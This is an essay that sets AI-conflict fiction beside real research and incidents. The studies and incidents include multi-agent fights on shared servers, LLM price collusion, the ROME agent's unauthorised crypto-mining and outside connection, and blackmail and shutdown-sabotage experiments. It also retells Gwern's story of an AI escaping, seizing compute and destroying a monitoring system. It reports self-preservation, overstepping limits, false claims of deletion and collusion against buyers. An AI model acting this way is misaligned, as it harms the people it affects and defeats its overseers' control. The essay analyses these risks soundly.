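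Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied AI agents in a setting somewhere between an experiment and ordinary use. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some helpfully and some trying to cause failures. Septryana (2026), in personal notes on the study also titled *Agents of Chaos*, puts the number of agents at six and lists what went wrong. Agents could not tell who had the authority to give them orders. One revealed 124 emails to people who had no right to see them. Others got stuck in loops that used up resources to no purpose.

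The loops are a useful corrective to the war stories because the agents wasted compute without trying to take it from anyone. A program caught in a loop can deprive other agents on a shared computer of as much compute as one that takes it deliberately. The other agents may not be able to tell the difference, which is how the fight over the backend began. Some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the loops do not show how often this would happen if everyone behaved normally.

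### What the conflicts were about and who could have stopped them

People caused the fight over the backend by giving agents incompatible instructions, and the Mythos 5 case by launching agents in the wrong place. Neither case required agents to have goals of their own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. In the backend case, a test of one agent told to rewrite the backend in Go would have found nothing alarming.

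The conflict was over control of a server in the first case, room to work in the second, processors in the Codex account, and places in a queue in the crowding experiment. Nothing was contested in the loops.

None of these cases meets the definition of loss of control. Anthropic's researchers could have stopped their agents at any time, but let the conflict run to see how it would end. People in ordinary workplaces would usually have the same power but might not notice the conflict in time. If agents can fight, settle the conflict and clean up afterwards within two hours, a manager who checks once a day will find one working backend and no obvious sign that two other teams have lost theirs. A simple remedy is to give each agent its own workspace and withhold administrator powers that its task doesn't require. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on common rules, but adds that its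 success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

The known harm is slight and consists of cancelled jobs, wasted running time and exposed emails. Nobody in these cases lost electricity, money they needed to live on or access to a hospital. The same conflict on a server that runs a payment system would be more serious, because customers would lose the service while it lasted.

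Experts rank several other AI risks above this one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The category of multi-agent risks covered conflict and collusion between AI systems, as well as failures that spread from one system to the next. It ranked outside the top five both for expected severity and when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks shared the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The margins were small, with false information in fifth place at 3.44.

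The expert panel gave all 24 risks, including those outside the top five, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. The 5% is therefore probably better read as a sign of serious concern than as a forecast.

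Rating risks one at a time may also understate the risk from multi-agent systems, which one panel member described as a catalyst for other risks more than a risk of their own. If a conflict between two agents disabled a bank, an expert could reasonably count the damage as a security failure or a lack of robustness. Another member expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off". The settlers in "Autofac" are in the same position, but only after a nuclear war. The panel answered between September and November 2025, before any of the cases in this section became public, and might have answered differently had it known about them.

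The panel also disagreed about who should prevent such conflicts. One member wanted the companies that run the networks between agents to check the identity behind every sensitive request. Saeri and colleagues treat the dispute about these companies as a moral one that more data would not settle, because it is about how much responsibility belongs to those who supply the infrastructure for a conflict but don't start it.

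### What a truce is worth

In "Autofac" and "Second Variety", machines that start fighting one another have no way to stop. Agents built on language models can explain themselves, and some use this ability to end conflicts they started by mistake. These truces make the plot less plausible for such agents, so a writer who wants an endless war between them now has to explain why they don't talk to one another.

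One explanation might be that the agents fail to share what they know. In the backend experiment, they needed to know that their orders conflicted, but each knew only its own. Anthropic tested this difficulty separately by having groups of four agents choose between two options. The information they all had favoured the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Mythos 5 did well at both sharing facts and making truces, which suggests a connection. Failure to share facts can't be the full explanation, though, because Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview also settled most of their conflicts within two hours.

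The agents also had unusually good conditions for peace. Each was dealing with copies of itself, so it could probably predict how the others would reason. Agents from different companies might misread one another more often. These agents' orders conflicted, but no owner had told them to win. Competing firms might well tell their agents to win, and an agent that then offered a truce would be disobeying.

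A truce also depends on each side believing what the other says. Septryana notes that agents in *Agents of Chaos* claimed to have deleted data that was still there. An agent that promises to remove its malicious code could also falsely claim to have done so, perhaps without knowing it. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on four sources, one of which lied at a rate the researchers set. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Simply making the models more suspicious would not be a good fix, because too much suspicion started the fight over the backend.

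Agents may reach an honest truce that leaves out the people it affects. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game as sellers of the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, known in economics as Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, which normally drives the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

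Its reasoning was sound from the sellers' point of view. Suppose the product costs each of three sellers 10, they all charge 14, and 120 people buy in each round. Every seller then makes a profit of 160 a round. A seller who cuts the price by a penny gets all 120 buyers and makes almost 480 that round, but if the other two respond by selling at cost, it makes nothing from then on. Keeping the price at 14 for three rounds earns as much as undercutting once, and every later round adds more profit. With eight sellers, it takes eight rounds to earn as much. The more rounds remain, the more sellers gain by keeping the price up, while buyers pay 4 more per item than they would if the sellers competed the price down to cost.

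The selling agents kept colluding after Anthropic removed every direct channel of communication between them. They read the public price list, which customers also need to see, and matched one another's prices to the penny.

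## Rival machines that join forces: Colossus and its variants

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, two enemy governments each build a computer to defend against the other. The computers join forces, and both governments lose control of their nuclear weapons. The stakes are far higher than when selling agents work together to keep a price up, which costs each buyer a little money.

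The American government puts its missiles under the command of Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. Nobody can switch it off or take the missiles back. The President says this should make the world safer, because the machine has no emotions and no one can tamper with it. Its chief designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a direct line to it. Guardian asks its builders for the same thing, and both governments agree. The machines begin with mathematics and move on to theories beyond human knowledge, exchanging them too fast for anyone to follow. The two leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the line.

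Colossus and Guardian both demand that the line between them be reopened. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the line is restored. The leaders give in, and in the novel the machines then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, one missile gets through and destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

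From then on the machines rule together. They aim both arsenals at the rest of the world and order the deaths of scientists who worked on Guardian. Forbin and his Soviet counterpart had planned to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, sets off a warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment.

The machines were on the same side in the first exchange of missiles, although it looks like a war between them. Each government faced a missile that only its own machine could stop, and both machines wanted the same concession.

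### The last decision that mattered

People lost the means of recovering control when the President activated Colossus, before anyone had heard of Guardian, because they could not reverse the handover of the missiles. Even without Guardian, Colossus could have threatened a city to get whatever it wanted, and its builders had made sure that nobody could interfere. Approving the line between the two machines was not the fatal mistake, because the leaders were able to reverse it. They cut the line, and it stayed cut until the missiles were in the air.

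The line between Colossus and Guardian made matters worse. Until the machines cooperated, the Soviet Union had a defence against Colossus that Colossus did not influence, and afterwards no country had one. But the leaders had never had firm control of Guardian either, so they lost only a possible counterweight to Colossus.

There was some sense in the handover, because a deterrent is weaker if a spy or a panicking official can disable it. But the protection against saboteurs also locked out the owner. The design lacked a way for the owner to get back in, which is hard to add without also giving saboteurs a target.

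Jones's best idea is that machines need not be enemies just because their owners are. Each machine has orders to protect its country from attack, and the surest way to do that is for the two machines to control all the missiles. Their orders were compatible from the start, unlike those of the Claude agents that reached truces on a shared server. The weakest part of the plot is how quickly the machines trust each other. Each has good reason to suspect that the other is lying to it for an enemy government, and Jones doesn't show how they rule this out.

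### Four variants

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines cooperate for people's benefit. In 2052, four Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small errors that have harmed people and companies linked to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects the Society of disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to make them look bad. The robot expert Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. They have extended the rule against harming a human being into a rule against harming humanity. Since they think humanity needs them, they quietly push their opponents aside.

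The harm is slight, and people are richer and at peace. But Byerley cannot check Calvin's reassuring explanation. Machines that cared only about staying in charge would also have pushed the Society aside and kept quiet about it.

In Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), by contrast, an old computer works against its successor. *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick’s Vulcan’s Hammer* (He, 2025) recounts how Vulcan 2 works out that Vulcan 3 will develop something like the survival drive of a living organism, and so starts the Healers, a movement of people opposed to Vulcan 3. The official who supplies Vulcan 3's data tells it nothing about them, but it detects them with mobile units it has built to collect information for itself. Vulcan 3 destroys Vulcan 2, and a group of Healers then reaches the underground level where Vulcan 3 stands and blows it up. People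 win because an older machine organised them in time and because their enemy is in one place that they can reach, two advantages they lack against Colossus.

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016) also sets one AI against another. The programmer Harold Finch has built a surveillance system, the Machine, to predict terrorist attacks for the American government. A rival system, Samaritan, hunts the Machine and the small team that works with it. The Machine defends people, but the public has no more say over it than over Samaritan. When the Machine hides in the electricity grid, Samaritan causes power failures to destroy it, and the people who lose electricity don't know about the conflict.

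In *Reign of Steel* (1997), a setting for the role-playing game GURPS, the AIs are allies first and rivals later. A computer in Manila wakes others around the world, and together they kill all but about 40 million people, first with engineered diseases and then in open war. The victors disagree about whether to exterminate or enslave the survivors, and about how to use the world's resources. To avoid another war, they divide the world into 18 zones, one for each AI, and ban the creation of any more. But the Tokyo AI secretly breaks the ban by building four lesser AIs, an experiment by the Brisbane AI devastates New Zealand, and some of the AIs begin to help human resistance groups against their rivals.

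### When rivals should fight and when they should bargain

A theory of war between countries helps predict which of these plots to expect. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. If both sides know this, there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting, so an explanation of a war has to show what kept them from reaching it.

For example, two AI systems, North and South, both want the same 100 units of electricity. A war would destroy 30 units and leave 70 for the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, each would get an average of 35 units from fighting. Any split that gives each more than 35, such as 50–50 or 60–40, is better for both.

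A stronger side can demand more, but both sides can still gain from a deal. If North would win 80% of the time, war is worth 56 units to North and 14 to South, so both would do better with a 70–30 split. Whatever the odds, the two expected gains from war add up to 70, so the two sides can always share the other 30 units by settling.

Fighting makes more sense when the contested thing is useless if divided. If North and South each need at least 60 units, no split satisfies both, and each might prefer an even chance of winning 70 to a certain 50. Fearon considers this explanation for fighting possible but less convincing than others, because the sides can usually take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots. A coin toss for all 100 units gives each side the same chance as war does and destroys nothing. The Claude agents' tournament worked roughly this way, since the server could run only one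 version of the program.

### Why rational machines might still fight

Two problems can prevent a deal even if everyone reasons well. One is private information combined with a reason to bluff. North thinks the odds are probably even, but sees a 30% chance that South has a hidden weapon and would win 80% of the time. A South with the weapon expects 56 units from war, so North must offer 57 to be sure of peace, keeping 43. If North offers 36 instead, an ordinary South accepts and North keeps 64. An armed South refuses and fights, which leaves North with 14 on average. The low offer gives North 49 units on average, more than the 43 it would keep by offering 57, so North makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war.

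South could announce that it has the weapon, but it would say the same if it didn't, to get the better offer. Showing the weapon would prove South's strength, but North might then learn how to defeat it.

The other problem is that one side may be unable to bind itself to a promise. If South is about to gain enough processors to have a 90% chance of winning a war next year, North could then expect only 7 units from fighting, so South could force it to accept 8. South may promise today to keep to an equal split, but nothing would make it do so later. Fighting now is worth 35 units to North, so it attacks, although both sides would be better off if South could guarantee its promise. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power make this kind of breakdown likely. AI systems may be especially prone to such shifts, because a new version or a delivery of processors can change a system's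 abilities much faster than a country can build an army.

Unlike a government, an AI system might also win its rival's trust by handing over a copy of itself, so that the rival could test how the copy behaves after making a promise. This would partly explain why Colossus and Guardian trust each other so suddenly. But the rival would need to know that the copy was genuine and that the original would not change afterwards. In *Reign of Steel*, a promise that sounds easy to check turns out not to be, because the other AIs do not know about Tokyo's four extra machines.

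### Deals that leave people out

Every settlement so far has divided all 100 units between North and South. If households had been using 40 of them, an equal split would be a success for both machines but would cut the households off completely. In this kind of bargaining, the least a party will accept is what it could get by fighting, so households that can do nothing to the machines have no guaranteed minimum. Control over something both machines need, such as a power line that people can still switch off, would help them. The governments in *Colossus* gave up that kind of control when they handed over the missiles. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, includes a similar deal between American and Chinese AIs.

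War between the machines would not necessarily be better for the households, since it would destroy some of the same electricity. It might also be more likely than the example suggests. Fearon's argument depends on the costs falling on whoever decides to fight. He sets aside wars in which leaders gain and citizens lose, though he considers them very important in practice. Wars between machines could usually be of this kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) is part of a series of essays that makes the same distinction, between conflict that is costly to advanced AI systems and conflict that is costly only to people. If a fight would black out a city but leave both systems' own supplies intact, neither system has much reason to settle.

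People therefore can't rely on machines either to fight each other or to agree. Some forms of rivalry help people, and the most familiar is competition between shops.

### Price agreements that nobody ordered

Buyers are in much the same position as the households, since they have no part in any bargain between sellers. Pricing software also provides the clearest evidence in the real economy of machines cooperating in ways that harm people.

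In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, which could easily buy pricing software from 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so to identify them they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations without local competitors gained nothing from the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 28% where both of two competing stations used the software, and found no change where only one did.

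Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped a lone user or a local monopoly. The pattern fits the view that the programs had stopped undercutting each other. Other markets may differ. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, cites research in which faster pricing technology at only some sellers raised every seller's prices.

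The petrol stations' software predates the current language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested these models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of its own product for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but not exchange messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or say that the competitor was a machine. They ran the experiment 42 times in total, using two versions of the instructions.

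Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. One version included a reminder to the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, for a product that cost 1 to make. Full competition would have produced a price of 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The other version only restated the aim of making a profit, and it led to even higher prices. In February 2026, after two years of progress in AI, Fish and colleagues repeated this second version with GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, compared with a profit of 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under a monopoly.

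Avoiding a price war was part of the reason. When the researchers rewound the runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such thoughts affect behaviour, but they can't be the whole explanation, because only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

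The agents did not always respond to incentives as theory predicts. A seller who cares little about future profits has more reason to undercut today, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience. But when Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer early profits to later ones, the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents also wrote about price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction mentioned the future.

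How sellers set up their agents can matter as much as which model they choose. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a market where the cheapest seller wins, as in Anthropic's pricing game, which makes collusion harder. Agents that chose a price each round from a full record of past prices could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results. Every 25 rounds, they chose a set of prices and a probability for each, which the system used to pick prices at random until the next update. When two agents of this second kind competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

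Most older learning algorithms also ended up competing in this market, although pairs that learned only from their own profits could take millions of rounds to do so. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss the reason for high prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that cooperation is harder with more sellers, both in theory and in laboratory experiments with people. The stories happen to follow this pattern, with two machines merging completely in *Colossus* and 18 cheating and spying on one another in *Reign of Steel*. Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models did this without communicating directly, each concentrating on different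 goods. The machines in *Reign of Steel* similarly divide territory into zones.

These pricing agents made money at buyers' expense for the firms that used them, whereas Colossus and Guardian turned against their own governments. The agents' cooperation is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems would cooperate against their owners.

An obvious precaution is to keep the systems apart, as the two leaders in *Colossus* tried to do. This did not work in Anthropic's pricing game, where the sellers could still read the public price list. It also failed in the 2026 evaluation whose agents tried to fool their grader. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they pooled their findings, and about 700 of the 1,200 went on to take part in a breach of Hugging Face, an open-source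 AI platform.

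## Programs that take computers to finish a task: Avogadro Corp and the ROME incident

A program can take resources from people even when no other AI opposes or helps it. In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an email program acquires thousands of its company's servers by altering the emails its staff send one another. *The Lost Kickstarter Campaign* (Hertling, 2014) traces the idea to a lunchtime argument in which a friend said that programmers weren't clever enough to create an AI as clever as themselves, and challenged Hertling to describe how it could happen.

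The program, ELOPe, is a new feature of the email service run by Avogadro, a thinly disguised Google. It uses the recipient's earlier emails to reword a message so that the recipient is more likely to agree. It works very well, but it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, and its lead developer, David Ryan, has hidden this from the company's leaders. The executive responsible for the servers gives the team two weeks to reduce the load or lose access. A few days before the deadline, with no solution found, Ryan secretly changes the program so that it intercepts every company email that mentions ELOPe and rewrites it in the project's favour.

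At first Ryan gets what he hoped for. The project receives 5,000 servers diverted from other divisions, according to the reviews in Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, and specialists arrive to make the code faster. Then people who look too closely at the project are locked out of their accounts. A false lead sends the chief architect, Mike Williams, to Wisconsin just when Ryan needs him. Gene Keyes, an auditor who distrusts computers and keeps his records on paper, begins to find financial oddities that all suggest the same conclusion.

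### From better emails to more servers

Ryan changes ELOPe so that it helps the project, and because a shortage of servers threatens the project, helping it means getting more servers. ELOPe's goal leads to acquiring resources more directly than that of Omohundro's chess robot, because Ryan makes the project's success the goal itself. The novel is therefore less about instrumental goals than about a badly chosen instruction, written by a man who was afraid of losing his work.

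Small gains in persuasion can be enough for ELOPe because they compound when a decision passes through several people. If a request for servers needs the approval of four managers, each of whom would normally agree half the time, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If better wording raises each manager's chance of agreeing to 80%, it succeeds about 41% of the time. Each manager sees only a sensible message from a colleague, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

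The plot depends on ELOPe suddenly becoming more capable when it starts to deal with its opponents. Sending Williams away at the right moment is much harder than rewording a message to suit one reader, because the program has to know who threatens the project and what they are about to do. Hertling needed that leap in 2011, but a writer today could start with an AI agent that already plans and uses tools. The plot also requires Ryan's employer to let one program read and alter everyone's email without leaving a trace that anyone checks, which is still an avoidable choice.

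By the end, ELOPe seems to be promoting peace agreements and stabilizing financial markets, and its creators have to ask whether to shut it down at all. Their difficulty resembles Byerley's in "The Evitable Conflict", since a program that edits people's messages is also well placed to make itself look useful.

### Software that spreads overnight

In the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), the program relies on evolution instead of persuasion. Leon Tsarev is a schoolboy who hopes to study biology. His uncle runs a botnet, a network of infected computers, for Russian criminals. The botnet is shrinking, and the criminals threaten both of them to make Leon restore it. He writes a virus called Phage that can evolve and can copy useful code from the machines it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. His uncle releases it on 5,000 computers while Leon sleeps.

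When Leon wakes up, most of the world's connected devices are running only Phage. Phones, vehicles and door locks have stopped working, and New York burns because the fire engines can't move. ELOPe's private network survives only by using much of its capacity for defence. Later versions of Phage combine into larger programs, and eventually one becomes aware of its surroundings. According to Fourmilab's review of the next novel, Phage almost destroyed technological civilisation within a day without knowing what it was doing.

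Phage is a virus meant to recover a criminal's lost computers, which it can do only by taking over more computers. It needs no plan because it spreads through selection, like the programs in Ray's Tierra. Unlike those programs, it runs outside a simulation, on processors that had been running people's ambulances and telephones.

Phage's speed of spread is less far-fetched than it sounds, because growing from 5,000 devices to ten billion takes about 21 doublings, or one every 23 minutes over an eight-hour night. It is much harder to believe that software written in a hurry by a beginner would run on phones, cars and door locks, which use different processors and operating systems. Evolution could in principle solve this, but most random changes to a program break it, and selection cannot improve how well a version runs on cars until it runs on one at all. Phage can borrow working code from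 its hosts, which makes this easier, though it would still need to identify which code was useful.

Phage is also strangely conspicuous for a parasite. Owners notice when a device does nothing but run Phage, and they can unplug it. Over a longer period, selection ought to favour versions that leave the host usable. Hertling avoids this problem by having Phage win before anyone reacts.

### A training run that nobody was watching

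*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts with a researcher who needs one more experiment to satisfy a reviewer. He launches an overnight training run, too small to fall under the reporting rules, and goes out to the bars. HQU, the system in training, practises on a huge range of tasks and learns that taking control of its surroundings is a good way to solve most of them. At three in the morning its abilities jump, but the graphs show only a small bump, and nobody is watching them.

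HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns against people to make paperclips, and considers whether it might be Clippy. It puts the chance at about 0.001%. But an AI that seized the computers that calculate its reward could set the reward as high as it liked. If that were worth more than 100,000 ordinary rewards, even a 0.001% chance of it would be worth more than an ordinary reward HQU was sure to get. HQU begins to act as Clippy would, treats its own actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and copies itself to a computer outside the company.

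From there, the story is mostly about compute. Clippy makes several hundred million dollars from a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends it on rented processors at $50 million an hour. It then takes over about a billion devices. After a week it has used roughly nine times as much compute as people had ever used for their largest training runs.

Gwern explains why Clippy takes more computers. Clippy plans by searching through possible actions, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 200 points to its Elo rating, a chess rating scale used to predict results. Against an equal opponent, 200 extra points raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 76%. A hundredfold increase in compute would raise it to 91%, and a ten-thousandfold increase to 99%. The gains shrink, so a program with a modest goal might stop early, but Clippy's expected reward is so large that another percentage point is always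 worth gaining. The calculation comes from games with fixed rules, though, and extra search may help much less when success depends on facts that the program doesn't have.

People in the story have a powerful AI of their own, a government system called LevAIthan. It consists of many weaker models, and people can read the messages these models send each other, which keeps the system under control but makes it slow. It eventually tells its managers to shut everything down. They lack the authority, so they run the analysis again to be sure. While they wait, Clippy uses hijacked drones to destroy LevAIthan's computers. When people finally cut off large parts of the internet, they disable law-abiding companies and cause a global recession, but much of Clippy's network keeps running.

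Gwern acknowledges that the story depends on luck. HQU makes "a subtly better choice than usual", and the story offers several technical accidents, any one of which could explain it. This is a fair defence against the objection that detailed plots are improbable. But the plot also depends on the alarms failing when HQU copies itself, and on two valuable software flaws turning up within about three days. If such a small run could lead to this discovery, it is also unclear why the larger systems in the same world had not made it earlier.

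### What the firewall recorded

Clippy turns to cryptocurrency for money to rent processors. In the ROME incident, processors were diverted from training an AI model to mining cryptocurrency, or running calculations that a currency's network rewards with coins. The account comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team on how it built ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. The model has 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which about 3 billion are active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

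The team used reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a scoring system rates the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle repeats many times, in many sandboxes at once.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations came back at irregular intervals in several runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions that led to the traffic.

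*Let It Flow* reports that the agent diverted processors from training to mining and, in the most striking case, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened human supervision. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to finish the work. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". It doesn't report how many episodes or processors were involved, or whether the mining earned anything.

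The researchers responded by sorting the problems in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not check or trust. They then built new tasks with hidden traps, paired them with examples of safe solutions, and used them in later training. In one task, an agent editing code could finish faster by changing protected system files. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* also reports tighter restrictions on the model, but the team's account of the incident describes only new data and tests.

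### A goal or a by-product

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the incident to the theory of instrumental goals. The Block goes further, saying the agent apparently decided that more computing resources and money would help with its tasks. On this reading, ROME is a small, real example of Clippy's behavior. The team's phrase "instrumental side effects" gives this reading some support. So does the combination of mining with an outside connection, since money and access are useful for many purposes.

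But mining uses up compute. An agent that wanted more processors for its task would have used them on the task, and coins would have helped only if it could spend them, presumably before the episode ended. Nobody has published any reasoning by the agent that describes such a plan. The word "instrumental" may also mean only that the actions arose while the agent was using its tools.

Trial and error offers a simpler explanation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, half of them succeed, and ten happen to include mining that has no effect on the result. About five of those ten should succeed. If eight succeed by luck, training will make mining more common. In the next batch, fewer than half of the attempts with mining may succeed, and training would make it less common. Mining would therefore come and go, which fits the irregular alerts. This doesn't explain why the agent first tried mining.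 It may have picked up the idea from text about servers, where hidden mining programs are a familiar problem.

A third possibility is that the mining was part of a task. A commenter in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, quotes a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, the model was investigating unusually high processor use on a server and simulated a mining program to create something suspicious to find, and everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox. This is plausible as an account of one episode, but it conflicts with *Let It Flow*, which describes behaviour outside the sandbox's intended limits and a connection to an outside address.

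ROME may not have done the mining. Another commenter points out that the incident appears in the chapter on preparing data, before the chapter on training. Stronger models had produced many of the examples ROME learned from, so one of them might have been responsible. The report refers to reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME, but the order of events is unclear.

On the published evidence, ROME's behavior seems more likely to have been a by-product or a misunderstanding of its task than the pursuit of a goal of acquiring resources. The incident is better evidence about detection, because a firewall alerted the team to the problem while its training graphs gave no warning. In *Avogadro Corp*, Keyes's paper records similarly reveal the problem, because the program can rewrite the company's email but not his files. The ROME incident used up processor time and exposed the team to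 legal trouble, but it was not a loss of control because the team could still stop its agent.

### Experiments on survival and resources

Experiments make it easier to tell a goal from a by-product, because researchers can repeat a situation and change one part of it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test to avoid being shut down. The Block lists this test among the precedents for ROME. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email at an invented company and had an assigned goal. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

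Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the models behaved normally, so the blackmail was a response to the situation rather than random noise. But the researchers had made the means of blackmail obvious and left the models few other options. The percentages show what a model may do in that situation, but not how often the situation would arise.

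Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, used a much more ordinary setting. A model worked through simple mathematics problems on a computer, then learned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

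Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models were trying to obey two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that the shutdown came first, even if problems remained unsolved, the interference stopped. This counts against a general drive to survive, but it is less reassuring about instrumental goals, because a model that disables a shutdown program to finish its problems is doing what the chess robot does. The tendency was weak enough for one clear sentence to override it. Schlatter and his co-authors later found that clear instructions did not always work, and that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions.

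In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested competition for resources more directly. They placed agents in a simulated grid world where every action used energy and agents died when they ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and the researchers did not tell them to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents often shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases.

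In another version, the agents had orders to fetch treasure. All of them obeyed when the route was safe, but only 33% did when it led through deadly poison. Of these results, this is the clearest example of agents putting survival ahead of a task, but it has an innocent explanation. Language models learn from stories and games in which characters avoid death and fight over food, and a grid world with energy, poison and an attack command looks a lot like a game. An agent playing such a game in the usual way would behave as these did, whether or not it would take electricity from a real household.

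## People as a power source and people as rival users: The Matrix, Hyperion and data centres

Households already compete with AI for electricity and lose out when the price rises, although no AI agent has attacked a household to get it. In two well-known stories, people are themselves a resource that machines use. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by the Wachowskis, machines keep people as batteries. In Dan Simmons's four Hyperion novels (1989 to 1997), a society of feuding AIs borrows people's brains to think with. Arithmetic rules out using people as batteries, but it does not quite rule out using their brains for computation.

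### Why a person makes a poor battery

Before *The Matrix* begins, people have lost a war against intelligent machines. They blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines began growing people in pods and using their body heat for power. A simulation of the year 1999 occupies the prisoners' minds. In the transcript in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus, the rebel who explains this to the hero, says that a body generates more "bio-electricity" than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat, which the machines combine with "a form of fusion".

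Neither number measures power. Voltage alone doesn't determine how much energy a battery holds. A BTU is a unit of energy, about 1,055 joules, but Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce 25,000 of them. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* puts a resting person's output at 356 BTUs an hour, and at that rate it would take nearly three days. The rate equals about 104 watts, which fits the usual engineering figure of 100 to 120 watts that Dedoimedo (2026) uses.

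The machines could turn very little of this into electricity. Heat does useful work only when it flows towards something colder, and physics sets an upper limit on the share that any engine can extract:

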